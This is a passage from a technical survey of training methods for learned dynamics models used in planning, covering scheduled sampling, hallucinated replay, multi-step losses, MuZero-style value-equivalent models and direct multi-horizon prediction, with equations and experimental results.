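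Recent work on other kinds of model fits this advice. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) trains networks to simulate physical equations. One method it compares, pushforward, rolls the model out for several steps and then corrects its last prediction. Extending these rollouts from four steps to eight raised the error at both short and long horizons, in some cases by about 15%. For *Seq-Flow* (2026), a probabilistic forecasting method, training rollouts of at most four steps were enough for stable forecasts over far longer periods. *Seq-Flow* also uses a running average of the model's recent parameters to keep the training inputs from shifting too quickly. The averaging addresses the same instability as Talvitie's separate models and needs far fewer resources, but it has no comparable guarantee.

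### What is the reward in a state that can't occur?

Planning needs predicted rewards as well as predicted states, and a flawed model produces states that have no true reward. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, studies a version of the game Shooter in which the shape of the explosion after a hit shows how many points the hit earned. If the model predicts each pixel from too small a patch around it, it can't produce the explosion correctly. The resulting image never occurs in the real game, so no recorded reward applies to it. Even a reward function that is right for every real image could assign this one any value.

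The useful answer is the reward that the real game gave at the same step. Rewards can therefore use the same trick as states, pairing the model's state $z$ with the real reward for $s$. Under the same two assumptions as before, Talvitie proved that

$$\epsilon_{val} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,z,a)\sim H_t}\big|R(s,a)-\hat{R}(z,a)\big|,$$

where $R$ is the true reward and $\hat{R}$ the predicted one. Nothing in this bound requires the predicted states to be right. If a misshapen explosion always appears when the real game awards 20 points, the planner loses nothing as long as the reward model has learned to read it as 20. The bound is also at least as tight as one that adds up reward error on real states and hallucinated error in the dynamics.

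Talvitie compared three reward models: a hand-written one that recognises the correct explosions, one trained on real images, and one trained on images generated by the dynamics model. When the dynamics model's patches were too small to predict the explosions, planning with the hand-written rewards failed, even when hallucinated training kept the rollouts stable. The reward model trained on real images also did poorly. Planning with the one trained on generated images worked about as well as planning with a perfect model.

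The learned rewards beat the hand-written ones, even though the hand-written function made no errors on real images. This held even when the dynamics model could eventually become perfect, because a half-trained model also produces flawed explosions. But a reward model trained this way is fitted to the flaws of one dynamics model, so it has to change whenever that model does. It also has little to learn from where rewards are rare.

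### Scheduled sampling has the coin problem too

Researchers working on text encountered the same difficulty with *scheduled sampling*, which Bengio and colleagues introduced to reduce exposure bias. For each word of a training sentence, the model receives the real previous word with probability $p$ and otherwise receives one it generated, but the target is always the real next word. Training starts with $p=1$, which is teacher forcing, and $p$ is gradually lowered so that the model sees more of its own words once they are no longer nonsense.

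The method improved image captions. The two scores below measure overlap with human captions, and higher is better:

| Previous word in training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Always real | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Sometimes the model's own (scheduled sampling) | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Sometimes a random word from the dictionary | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Always the model's own | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Random words gave about half of the improvement in CIDEr, so part of the benefit seems to come from making the model less sensitive to any disturbance. Training on only the model's own words gave very poor results.

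By contrast, in *A graph neural network surrogate model for mesh-based crashworthiness prediction* (2025), a model of vehicle parts in a crash did best when it trained only on its own predictions. Its error grew more slowly than with scheduled sampling, which in turn beat teacher forcing. This may partly be because a simulated crash has one outcome, while an image has many valid captions. But having one correct answer is not enough. When Bengio and colleagues trained a grammatical parser only on its own outputs, the resulting parses were often invalid, even though most sentences have a single correct parse. The model's early predictions probably also have to be close enough to the truth to learn from.

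Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling can favour a wrong model however much data it has. Take sequences of just two symbols, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let $P$ be the true distribution and $Q$ the model's. The part of the objective that trains the second prediction is

$$p\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P(x_1)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[P(x_2\mid z)\,\Vert\,Q(x_2\mid z)\big]+(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q(x_1)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[P(x_2)\,\Vert\,Q(x_2\mid z)\big].$$

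KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one distribution fits another and is zero only when they match. The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, the model's input is a first symbol $z$ that it generated, but the target followed a different, real symbol that is not in the input. The model minimizes this term by ignoring $z$ and predicting the overall distribution of second symbols, $P(x_2)$.

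If the model has learned the first symbol correctly, the whole expression is smallest when

$$Q(x_2\mid z)=p\,P(x_2\mid z)+(1-p)\,P(x_2).$$

For Talvitie's coin, the second symbol always repeats the first. With $p=\tfrac12$, the best-scoring model repeats the first symbol only 75% of the time, and with $p=0$ it chooses the second symbol by a new coin toss. In longer sequences, according to Huszár, the method pushes the model to learn which symbols are common at each position and ignore what came before. Such a model recovers easily from mistakes because it hardly uses its input.

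Scheduled sampling helped win the 2015 captioning competition despite this flaw. Huszár suggests that this was because training stopped before the model reached the optimum. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the method's success depends partly on the schedule and the stopping point. The flaw disappears when the first symbol is certain, because $P(x_2)$ and $P(x_2\mid x_1)$ are then the same.

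### Comparing whole sequences

The contradiction comes from comparing one rollout with one recording. Huszár proposed training the model to generate whole sequences with the same distribution as real ones. *Professor Forcing* (2016) applies a similar idea to recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. A second network, the discriminator, learns to classify whether the first is running on real inputs or on its own outputs. The first network learns to make the two cases indistinguishable, while still learning to predict the training data.

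In the coin example, a discriminator correctly accepts a rollout of tails, tails even if the recording shows heads, heads, because both sequences occur in reality. A model that flips the coin again will sometimes produce heads, tails, which never occurs, so the discriminator can learn to reject it.

Training on a model's own predictions may make it leave out real possibilities. Huszár illustrates this with a true distribution that has two peaks and a model that can represent only one. Ordinary likelihood training spreads the model over both peaks and the gap between them, so the model generates outcomes that never happen. Objectives closer to the opposite extreme, including those of adversarial methods, tend to make the model fit the larger peak and miss the smaller one. A model that doesn't generate impossible states may be better for planning, but not if the peak it misses represents a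 rare crash.

### Keeping the random outcome the same

Self forcing, a recent method for video models, also matches distributions. Other work from 2025 and 2026 keeps the recorded next frame as the target but produces the flawed input differently. Talvitie suggested in 2014 that hallucinated replay could work in random environments if the model's samples shared the random outcome in the recording. *Resampling Forcing*, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling*, comes close to this. It applies to diffusion models, which generate a frame by starting from noise and removing it in steps. It adds some noise to real past frames and has the current model remove it. The restored frames contain flaws typical of the model but still largely show the same events, so the recorded next frame remains a sensible target.

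The amount of noise matters. Given a slightly noisy picture of a coin, the model redraws the same face with slightly wrong edges, but if the noise hides the face, it may draw the other one, and the contradiction returns. *Geometry as Address* (2026) therefore uses only low noise levels and a single restoration step, so that the past frames are "imperfect yet semantically consistent". *Lyra 2.0* (2026) also restores real frames in one step, mainly to save computation, since generating each past segment in full could take 35 steps. But light noise is unlikely to reproduce the large errors of a long rollout. *The Past Frames the Future* (2026), a survey of memory in video generation, likewise notes that histories built from real frames only approximate those a model works from in use.

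*BAgger* (Po, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's full errors. The method starts from real frames, lets the model continue until the picture deteriorates, and reverses the resulting video. The reversed video shows a recovery because it begins with flawed frames and ends with real ones. The input and target come from the same video, so they can't conflict as they might if the target came from a separate recording. The model then trains on both reversed and real videos, with "in reverse" added to the text prompts for the reversed ones.

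This is a clever solution for generating video from text prompts, where a clip of a person walking backwards is acceptable. It seems much less suitable for a dynamics model used in planning, because a reversed video of a falling cup shows the cup rising from the floor, and the recorded action no longer explains the motion.

*RynnUnify* (2026), a system for robots, still uses the original pairing. It replaces real starting frames, and sometimes the clips before them, with generated ones and keeps the recorded continuation as the target. If the generated clip leaves an object in a different place from the recording, the model learns to predict that the object jumps. The first real observation stays in the input as a reference for the scene, which may limit such differences but can't determine what happens later.

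Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Residual Prediction*, avoid the problem by training only on real histories. Their network first predicts the next piece of video from the text prompt and a noisy version of that piece, without seeing the past. It then uses the past only to add a correction. Scheduled sampling can also make a model rely less on its history, but by discarding real dependencies. Their method aims to remove only the dependence on information that the noisy input already contains.

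In their tests, a model that generated five-second videos piece by piece scored 6.14 points lower on a standard quality benchmark than one that generated all the frames together. The new method closed 4.68 points of that gap, and a related change in what the network predicts closed another 1.27. The benchmark rates visual quality and how well the videos match the prompt, so it can't show whether the model's predictions would be accurate enough for planning.

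## Does a loss over several steps give better rollouts?

Hallucinated replay and Data as Demonstrator (DaD) take a flawed prediction, treat it as a recorded input, and fit a one-step model to it. A *multi-step loss* scores the rollout itself. The model starts from a real state $s_t$ and predicts $h$ steps ahead under the recorded actions, and the loss compares every prediction with the recording:

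$$L(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{h} \alpha_j \lVert \hat{s}_{t+j} - s_{t+j} \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{s}_{t+j} = f_\theta(\hat{s}_{t+j-1}, a_{t+j-1}), \qquad \hat{s}_t = s_t .$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ set how much each horizon counts, and $h = 1$ gives ordinary one-step training. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters $\theta$ using a gradient backpropagated through the whole chain of predictions. A change in $\theta$ affects the third prediction directly, and indirectly through the first two. DaD leaves out the indirect effects.

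In the earlier example, the state starts at 1, and the true system multiplies it by 0.9 at each step while the model multiplies it by $a = 0.95$. Fitting only DaD's first added pair, (0.95, 0.81), gives $a = 0.853$. Minimizing only the two-step term of a multi-step loss gives $a \times a = 0.81$, so $a$ takes the correct value of 0.9.

### A harder function to minimise

For this system, the one-step loss $(a - 0.9)^2$ is a parabola with one minimum. The $j$-step term is $(a^j - 0.9^j)^2$, a polynomial of degree $2j$. With $j = 2$ it has two minima, at 0.9 and $-0.9$, so it isn't convex. At $a = -0.9$, the model predicts every second state correctly but gets the sign of the others wrong. Adding the one-step term removes the second minimum only if that term carries more than about 29% of the weight. With less, gradient descent can still get stuck at a negative $a$. The slot-car paper, *Data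 as Demonstrator*, suggests that one-step training is so common because the multi-step loss is non-convex and has awkward derivatives.

The size of the gradient is a separate problem. For the $j$-step term it is $2(a^j - 0.9^j)\,j\,a^{j-1}$, which at 20 steps is tiny on one side of the solution and huge on the other:

| Current $a$ | Gradient of the one-step term | Gradient of the 20-step term |
|---|---|---|
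| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.000009 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 1,616 |

A learning rate small enough for $a = 1.1$ would barely change a model at $a = 0.5$. In a neural network, a product of matrices replaces $a^{j-1}$, with one matrix for each rollout step. Each matrix describes how its step stretches or shrinks a small change in the input. The factors that make errors compound in a rollout therefore also make gradients explode.

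*Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (List, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies a theorem that, in a chaotic system, the gradient of a loss over several steps grows without limit as the rollout gets longer. It adds that a network early in training can behave chaotically even if the real system doesn't. For this reason, researchers often start training with short rollouts and then lengthen them. In *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025), longer rollouts increased both the loss and the size of the gradients, while feeding in real states made training more stable.

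Long chains also use a lot of memory, because the backward pass needs the network's internal values from every step. *Truncated backpropagation* splits the rollout into windows and propagates gradients only within each window. *Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models* (2026) describes this as trading gradient accuracy for memory. *Learning the Entropic Relaxation* (2026) warns that truncation ignores longer-range effects. One of its schedules picks time steps from the whole rollout, with few near the start and more near the end, where errors have had longer to compound.

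### From lagged error to latent overshooting

Researchers accept these difficulties because an effect that matters later may not show up in one-step errors. *Learning first-order Markov models for control* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of a position that moves by $+1$ or $-1$ at each step with equal probability. After $T$ steps, the variance of the position is $T$ if the moves are independent and $T^2$ if every move repeats the first. A model that predicts from the current position alone makes the same one-step predictions in both cases and always gives a variance of $T$. Such a model would badly underestimate how far a helicopter drifts in a steady wind.

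Their remedy was to maximize the discounted log-likelihood of all later states, $\sum_k \gamma^k \log P_\theta(s_{t+k} \mid s_t)$, instead of only the next one. They tested it on a grid where 30% of moves failed and pushed the agent in a direction that could persist. The model could not represent this persistence, so the new objective compensated by increasing the model's noise. When the direction persisted strongly, the resulting policies stayed farther from penalized squares and did better than those from a one-step model. Otherwise, the two did about equally well.

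Missing measurements have a similar effect. *RTS Smoother-Guided Learning of Physics-Based Neural Differential Models* (2026) points out that an error in the dynamics of an unmeasured variable may barely affect the measured ones after one step and become clear only several steps later. In its example, a one-step model diverged from the true trajectory early, while a model trained over a longer horizon stayed closer.

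In 2005, Abbeel, Ganapathi and Ng, in *Learning vehicular dynamics, with application to modeling helicopters*, used the squared error over all horizons up to $H$, which they called the *lagged error*. To avoid the non-convex problem, their algorithm alternates between two operations:

1. Roll out the current model and hold the predicted states fixed.
2. Solve a least-squares problem for new parameters, so that the predicted *changes* over $h$ steps add up to the recorded change, and move the model part of the way towards them.

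Like DaD, this ignores how the predicted states depend on the parameters, but it spreads the correction over all the steps. In the worked example, the predicted changes from states 1 and 0.95 must add up to $-0.19$, which gives $a = 0.903$, much closer to the true value than DaD's 0.853.

The researchers tested the algorithm on flight data from two radio-controlled helicopters, with a horizon of two seconds, or 20 steps. Models fitted to the lagged error consistently predicted held-out flights better than the same models fitted to one-step error. On the larger dataset, fitting to the lagged error took 80 minutes, compared with less than a second for one-step error.

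*Latent overshooting* brought the multi-step loss to models that learn from images. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced it in 2019 with PlaNet, an agent that plans in a learned latent state. Ordinary training of such a model compares the latent state predicted one step ahead with the state the network infers after seeing the next image. Latent overshooting also compares that inferred state with predictions made two or more steps earlier. Because it compares latent states, the model doesn't have to generate an image for every extra prediction. For predictions of more than one step, the gradient doesn't reach the inferred state, so training moves the prediction towards the inferred state, which is based on more images.

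In PlaNet, latent overshooting substantially improved a purely deterministic version of the model but slightly reduced the performance of the main design, which combines deterministic and random parts.

### How much does the gradient through time add?

A multi-step loss trains the network on its own predictions, as DaD does, and also lets the gradient flow between steps. To separate these effects, researchers can run the same rollout and compute the same loss, but cut the gradient between steps. In the scalar example, this reduces the slope from $j\,a^{j-1}$ to $a^{j-1}$, so the 20-step term keeps a twentieth of its gradient. Unlike DaD, this method makes a new rollout for every update and doesn't keep pairs from earlier models.

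Lin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroll*, made this comparison with a network that simulates hair on a moving head. They tested on one hairstyle over 850 frames:

| Training | Mean rollout error | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|
| One step, with noise added to the input | 10.10 cm | 0.38 |
| Always 10 steps | 2.96 cm | 2.51 |
| Random length, 1 to 10 steps | 2.85 cm | 1.15 |
| Random length, 1 to 10 steps, gradient cut | 2.90 cm | 1.05 |
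| Random length, 1 to 30 steps | 3.24 cm | 2.64 |

Nearly all the improvement came from training on the network's own predictions. Passing gradients between steps reduced the error by less than 2%. Hair may be an easy case, though, because its shape depends little on what happened more than ten frames earlier, so passing gradients back through more steps would not help much.

List and colleagues found similar results across several physical systems, including chaotic ones. Full gradients gave the most accurate models, and cut gradients gave models that were nearly as accurate. The gap should widen for long rollouts, because the discarded part of the gradient grows quadratically with the number of steps, while the remaining part grows linearly. Lin and colleagues summarise those results as showing that models with cut gradients improved only up to a certain horizon, while full gradients could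 be used with much longer horizons.

Including a conventional physics solver could improve rollouts more than training with full gradients. In List and colleagues' tests, a network that corrected such a solver and was trained with cut gradients could do substantially better than a network that replaced the solver and was trained with full gradients. This is useful in practice because most existing solvers can't provide gradients.

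### Noisy data and the weights on each horizon

Measurement noise is another reason to use a loss over several steps. In *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024) start with the scalar system, where the starting state is known to be exactly 1 and later observations have noise of variance $\sigma^2$. An observation after one step estimates $a$ with variance $\sigma^2$. An observation after two steps estimates $a^2$, and its square root estimates $a$ with a variance of about $\sigma^2 / (4a^2)$. For $a = 0.9$, this is 31% of the one-step variance, because $a^2$ changes 1.8 times as fast as $a$.

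This advantage disappears at long horizons. The $j$-step observation changes with $a$ at a rate of $j\,a^{j-1}$, which for $a = 0.9$ peaks at nine or ten steps. By 50 steps the rate is lower than at one step, because the starting state has almost no effect on the observation. A useful training horizon therefore depends on how long the starting state continues to affect the observations.

In real recordings, the inputs are noisy too, and this biases a one-step fit towards zero. If noise makes up a tenth of the variance in the recorded states, least squares gives $a = 0.81$ instead of 0.9, however much data there is. Fitting only the tenth step gives 0.89, because the bias from one noisy input is spread over ten steps.

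Choosing the weights $\alpha_j$ is less straightforward. If squared error grows exponentially with the horizon, equal weights let the last few steps dominate the loss. Benechehab and colleagues make $\alpha_j$ proportional to $\beta^j$, so a $\beta$ below 1 favours early steps and a $\beta$ above 1 favours late ones. They tried several values and kept the one with the best $R^2$ averaged over forecasts of 1 to 50 steps. ($R^2$ is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the average.)

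They tested losses over 2, 3, 4 and 10 steps on three simulated systems: a pole on a cart that has to be swung up, a swimming snake, and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah. They used eight datasets, with noise between 0 and 5% of the range of the states. With noise, the multi-step loss clearly improved $R^2$ on seven of the eight datasets, and on most of them the gain grew with the noise. The exception was HalfCheetah data from a half-trained policy, where they suspect that training settled on a poor solution.

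For the 10-step loss, the best $\beta$ averaged between 0.46 and 0.55 at every noise level. With these values, the first four steps carry more than 90% of the weight, so the loss effectively covers far fewer than ten steps. *Multi-timestep models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that putting weight on later steps made predictions worse at short horizons and better at long ones. Some systems train on a weighted sum of a teacher-forcing loss and a rollout loss, such as the latent model in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026).

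Better forecasts hardly improved control when Benechehab and colleagues trained policies on one of the cart-and-pole datasets. Without noise, the one-step model led to a return of nearly 700, losses over 2 and 4 steps did marginally better, and the 10-step loss did not help. With 1% noise, every model did much worse, and the models with the best $R^2$ gave no improvement over one-step training. Choosing $\beta$ by the policy's return instead gave a marginal gain. This was only one dataset, but it gives reason to doubt that a higher $R^2$ improves a policy much.

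All these losses use models that predict a single next state. Models that predict a distribution are harder to train this way because there is no exact formula for propagating uncertainty through nonlinear dynamics (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*). Sampling each prediction and taking its squared error avoids the need for a formula, but it trains the model to predict no uncertainty. If the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected loss against a target $y$ is $(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$, which is smallest at $\sigma = 0$. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* found this loss in the released code for a follow-up to the Robotic World Model, where it made the predicted variance collapse.

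### How many steps to train on

Lutter and colleagues measured how the training horizon affects planning, using model-predictive control on simulated tasks. Training on 3 to 5 steps worked best, although the planning horizon was more than 50 steps. The gain over one-step training was small on the cart-pole and walking-robot tasks. On two other tasks, spinning an object with a finger and catching a ball in a cup, the multi-step loss was necessary for a high reward.

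With very long training horizons, the reward on those two tasks fell, even though the prediction error over half a second kept falling. The cause isn't clear, but squared error favours averaged predictions, which may lack the detail a planner needs, such as the moment when a finger touches an object.

A dynamics model trained on short rollouts can be used for much longer ones. The Robotic World Model trains its dynamics model on eight-step rollouts and uses it for 100-step rollouts in policy training. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), which reports the same runs as *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, compares teacher forcing with rollout training after longer training than in the comparison described earlier. At 100 steps, teacher forcing had 2.58 times the error of rollout training, and at 368 steps it had 4.6 times the error.

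Other architectures benefited less. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, a feedforward network and a transformer trained with teacher forcing both diverged at 368 steps. Rollout training prevented this, but their normalised errors were 1.4 and 2.0, worse than the 0.94 from always predicting the training average. A recurrent state-space model diverged *with* rollout training, possibly because of a fault in the reimplementation.

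Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, let the model's own uncertainty set the horizon. Five prediction heads share one recurrent network, and a training rollout stops when the heads disagree by more than a fixed threshold, but never before the fourth step. As the model improves, the rollouts grow towards a maximum of 32 steps. On data from a simulated four-legged robot, the results were:

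| Training horizon | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Total rollout steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| 32 | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Set by disagreement | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

In Zymla and colleagues' study, training on 8-step rollouts gave better 32-step forecasts than training on 32-step rollouts. The longer training rollouts helped only at forecast lengths well beyond 32 steps. The adaptive method gave the best 160-step forecasts and used the least computation. Lutter and colleagues had found that gradually lengthening the training rollouts lowered the reward. Zymla and colleagues judge the training schedule by prediction error instead, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

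*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured how far away a robot arm's goal can be before a model planning from images stops ranking an expert's actions above at least 90% of random alternatives. Planning rollouts were five steps long. Training on five steps instead of one extended this range from five to ten steps, but training on up to twenty extended it no further. With another image encoder, training on more steps did not help.

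The range is a coarse measure, since the researchers tested no distance between five and ten steps or between ten and twenty. More importantly, the remaining limit was the length of the plan, since a five-step plan can't reach a goal twenty steps away. Even with the real simulator in place of the model, which has no prediction error, success fell from 92% to 41% as the goal moved from five to twenty steps away. When the planning rollout was long enough to reach the goal, a model trained on five steps reliably ranked actions thirty steps ahead.

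### Scoring only what the planner needs

If lower state error doesn't reliably improve planning, another option is to stop scoring states. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues published in 2020, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games this way. One network turns recent observations into a hidden state, and a second updates the hidden state for each action. From the hidden state after $k$ actions, MuZero predicts the reward $\hat{r}_k$, the value $\hat{v}_k$ and the policy $\hat{p}_k$. The loss compares these with targets for the same moment in the recorded game:

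$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\ell_r(r_{t+k}, \hat{r}_k) + \ell_v(v_{t+k}, \hat{v}_k) + \ell_p(\pi_{t+k}, \hat{p}_k)\Big].$$

The target $r$ is the recorded reward, $v$ is an estimate of the total reward that followed, and $\pi$ describes how often MuZero's search tried each action. Training unrolls the model for $K = 5$ steps and backpropagates through all of them, halving the gradient at each step to keep it stable.

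This loss doesn't compare the hidden state with the real observation at the same step, so the model doesn't have to represent anything that affects neither rewards nor decisions, such as the blinking lights that ruined ordinary rollouts in Mini-Golf. It also doesn't have to generate a recognisable explosion to predict the points for a hit.

Compounding error is harder to see when a model predicts rewards and values instead of observations, because an engineer can compare a predicted reward or value with what followed, but not a predicted robot pose with the real one. A new task with different rewards requires retraining, because the hidden state may have dropped information that the task needs. Where rewards are rare, the model also learns less from each transition than it would by predicting the whole next state. EfficientZero, a 2021 successor to MuZero designed to learn from little data,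 therefore added a loss that trains the predicted hidden state to match the encoding of the real next observation. Removing this loss lowered its Atari scores more than removing either of its other two main changes.

MuZero also learns values for the policies that produced its data. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the model couldn't reliably evaluate policies unlike those, which limits how much planning with it can improve on the current policy.

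## Is it better to predict many steps at once?

The corrections so far keep the rollout and try to make it more accurate. *Direct prediction* avoids it. A direct model takes the starting state and the whole sequence of actions, and has a separate output or a separate network for each horizon $h$ up to some maximum $H$:

$$\hat{s}_{t+h} = g_h(s_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+h-1}), \qquad h = 1, \dots, H.$$

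To predict ten steps ahead, a planner calls the ten-step model $g_{10}$ once. The model never receives its own predictions as input, so its errors can't produce inputs unlike its training data.

Amplification remains because $g_h$ is itself steep in a system that magnifies small differences. For example, the graph of the rule "double the number and keep the fractional part" has two straight pieces, which are all a one-step model has to learn. After twenty applications, the graph has about a million pieces, and $g_{20}$ has to learn all of them.

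A direct model also has more to estimate. For a linear system with four state variables and one control input, a one-step model has 20 coefficients. A direct model for 20 steps has 80 outputs, and if each depends on the four starting values and all 20 inputs, the model has 1,920 coefficients. The training data also cover a smaller share of the possible inputs. With four possible actions, there are 65,536 different sequences of eight, and a recording contains only a few of them.

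The predictions for different horizons can also contradict each other. If $g_1$ multiplies the state by 0.92 and $g_2$ multiplies it by 0.79, no single system matches both, because multiplying by 0.92 twice gives about 0.85. To predict beyond $H$, the model still has to start from one of its own predictions.

### A separate network for each horizon

In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi and colleagues built M³, a direct model made of $H$ separate networks. When a policy chooses the actions, it needs to know the current state, so M³ predicts the state at step $h$ and adds the policy's action there to the action sequence. It then uses the original starting state and the extended sequence to predict the state at step $h+1$. A wrong prediction can still lead to a wrong action, but the predicted state is never fed back into the model.

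The case for M³ rests on two bounds on the value error over $H$ steps. Let $e_h$ be the one-step model's average error at step $h$ of the real trajectory, $E_h$ the direct model's average error $h$ steps ahead, and $K_R$ the most that the reward can change per unit of distance. The bounds are

$$\text{one-step: } K_R\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}(H-h)\,e_h, \qquad\qquad \text{direct: } K_R\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}E_h .$$

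The factor $H-h$ appears because a one-step model's mistake affects all the rewards that follow it. If every error equals $\epsilon$ and $H = 8$, the bound is $28K_R\epsilon$ for the one-step model and $7K_R\epsilon$ for the multi-step model.

That comparison is fair only if a direct model is about as accurate eight steps ahead as one step ahead. Asadi and colleagues argue that the error grows slowly, because a longer action sequence makes their type of network only slightly better at fitting random noise. But they assume the training error is the same at every horizon, which is doubtful because a network of fixed size has a harder function to fit at eight steps. In their proof, they also assume that the policy acts the same in the predicted state as in the real one, which holds for a blind policy but not for most others.

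The experiments used horizons of up to eight steps on three standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm, and landing a spacecraft. In one set of experiments, the agent averaged five model rollouts to estimate the value of its policy. Over 100 runs per task, M³ did at least as well as a one-step model. On the landing task, its predictions were also more accurate at the longer horizons.

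In another set of experiments, the agent used the model to look ahead before each action. M³ again helped more than the one-step model, mostly in the middle of training. Early on, the model and the value estimates were both poor, and by the end the value estimates were good enough without a model. Training $H$ networks takes $H$ times as much computation, but the total running time was always less than double. Eight steps is a short horizon, and it is unclear whether the advantage would last at 50 or 100.

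M³ can predict eight steps ahead in 128 ways, because it can split the eight steps into jumps of one to eight steps, in any order. The resulting predictions disagree, and on the two-link arm, averaging several of them gave a more accurate prediction than a single eight-step jump or eight single steps.

### Generating the whole trajectory together

In a random environment, a direct model that gives one answer per horizon predicts an average of the possible outcomes. For example, in a small game with a randomly moving ghost, a deterministic model predicted that the ghost would stay where it was. Asadi and colleagues therefore trained several networks for each horizon, one for each possible outcome, which improved planning in a test with two-step predictions.

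But separate sampling at each horizon can mix outcomes that don't belong together. For a coin that lands once and then stays put, the model might sample heads for step 2 and tails for step 3. A joint model generates all the states of a trajectory together, so they can match. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes one that learns the distribution

$$p(s_{t+1}, \dots, s_{t+H} \mid s_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1})$$

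with a diffusion model, which removes the noise from all the steps at once, and uses it for model-predictive control.

In *Diffusion World Model*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used joint generation to train policies from fixed datasets. Their model takes the current state, the current action and a target for the total reward, and generates the states and rewards that follow. They estimate an action's value by summing the generated rewards over $H$ steps and adding a learned value for the last generated state.

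They combined the model with two standard methods for learning from fixed data, TD3+BC and IQL, on nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots. A score of 1 is expert performance:

| Model used in training | TD3+BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.601 |
| One-step model | 0.368 | 0.432 |
| Transformer | 0.442 | 0.519 |
| Diffusion model | 0.679 | 0.641 |

With the one-step model, performance usually peaked at a horizon of one or two steps and then fell, while with the diffusion model it remained good even at 31 steps. The transformer replaced the diffusion model in the same method but generated the sequence piece by piece.

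The gain over one-step models is large, but joint generation may not account for all of it. The one-step rollouts follow the new policy's actions, which may be unlike any in the data. The diffusion model doesn't take future actions as input, so it generates the kind of behaviour found in the data, steered towards high reward. A policy therefore can't cause errors by choosing unfamiliar actions, but the model also can't predict what that policy would do. Ding and colleagues describe the method as a way of keeping value estimates close to the data. The diffusion model also did only about as well as using no model, and they name the amount of computation it needs as its most important limitation.

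PolyGRAD, another diffusion method, does account for the policy. It alternates between removing noise from the states and adjusting the actions toward what the policy would choose in those states.

### When the model sees the full state

Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, worked out when direct prediction is worth its cost in linear systems. The system is

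$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + B_w w_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t + D_v v_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the control input, $w_t$ a random disturbance, $y_t$ the observation and $v_t$ sensor noise. The system is stable, so disturbances die out. From a recording of $N$ steps, they fit three predictors of the next $H$ observations:

- a *single-step* model, fitted to one-step error and then rolled out
- a *direct* model, with separate coefficients for every horizon
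- a one-step model fitted to a multi-step loss over all $H$ steps.

Each predictor receives only the current observation and the control inputs.

If the observation is the full state, all three approach the best possible predictor as the data grow. The excess error, meaning the part that perfect knowledge of the system would remove, shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Multiplied by $N$, it approaches

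$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{single-step:}\quad & \operatorname{tr}\big(\Gamma_w\,[(M_{SS} + d_u I_H)\otimes I]\,\Gamma_w^\top\big)\\
\text{direct:}\quad & \operatorname{tr}\big(\Gamma_w\,[(M_{MS} + H d_u I_H)\otimes I]\,\Gamma_w^\top\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrix $\Gamma_w$ describes how the disturbances affect the states over the $H$ steps, $d_u$ is the number of control inputs, and $I_H$ is the identity matrix of size $H$. The $H \times H$ matrices $M_{SS}$ and $M_{MS}$ give the cost of estimating the effect of the starting state. Their entries in row $i$ and column $j$ are

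$$M_{SS}^{ij} = \operatorname{tr}\big((I - \Sigma_x^{-1}P_{\min(i,j)-1})\,(A^{|i-j|})^\top\big), \qquad M_{MS}^{ij} = \operatorname{tr}(A^{|i-j|}),$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the long-run covariance of the state and $P_k$ is the part of it that comes from the last $k$ disturbances, so $P_0 = 0$ and $P_{k+1} = AP_kA^\top + B_wB_w^\top$.

The input term of the direct model has an extra factor of $H$ because each output has its own coefficients for the inputs at all $H$ steps. In least squares, every extra coefficient adds error. The single-step model estimates the effect of an input once and reuses it at every step. Some of the direct model's coefficients should be zero, because an input can't affect an earlier state, but the analysis leaves them free for simplicity. Setting them to zero would reduce the input term, but the term would still grow with the horizon.

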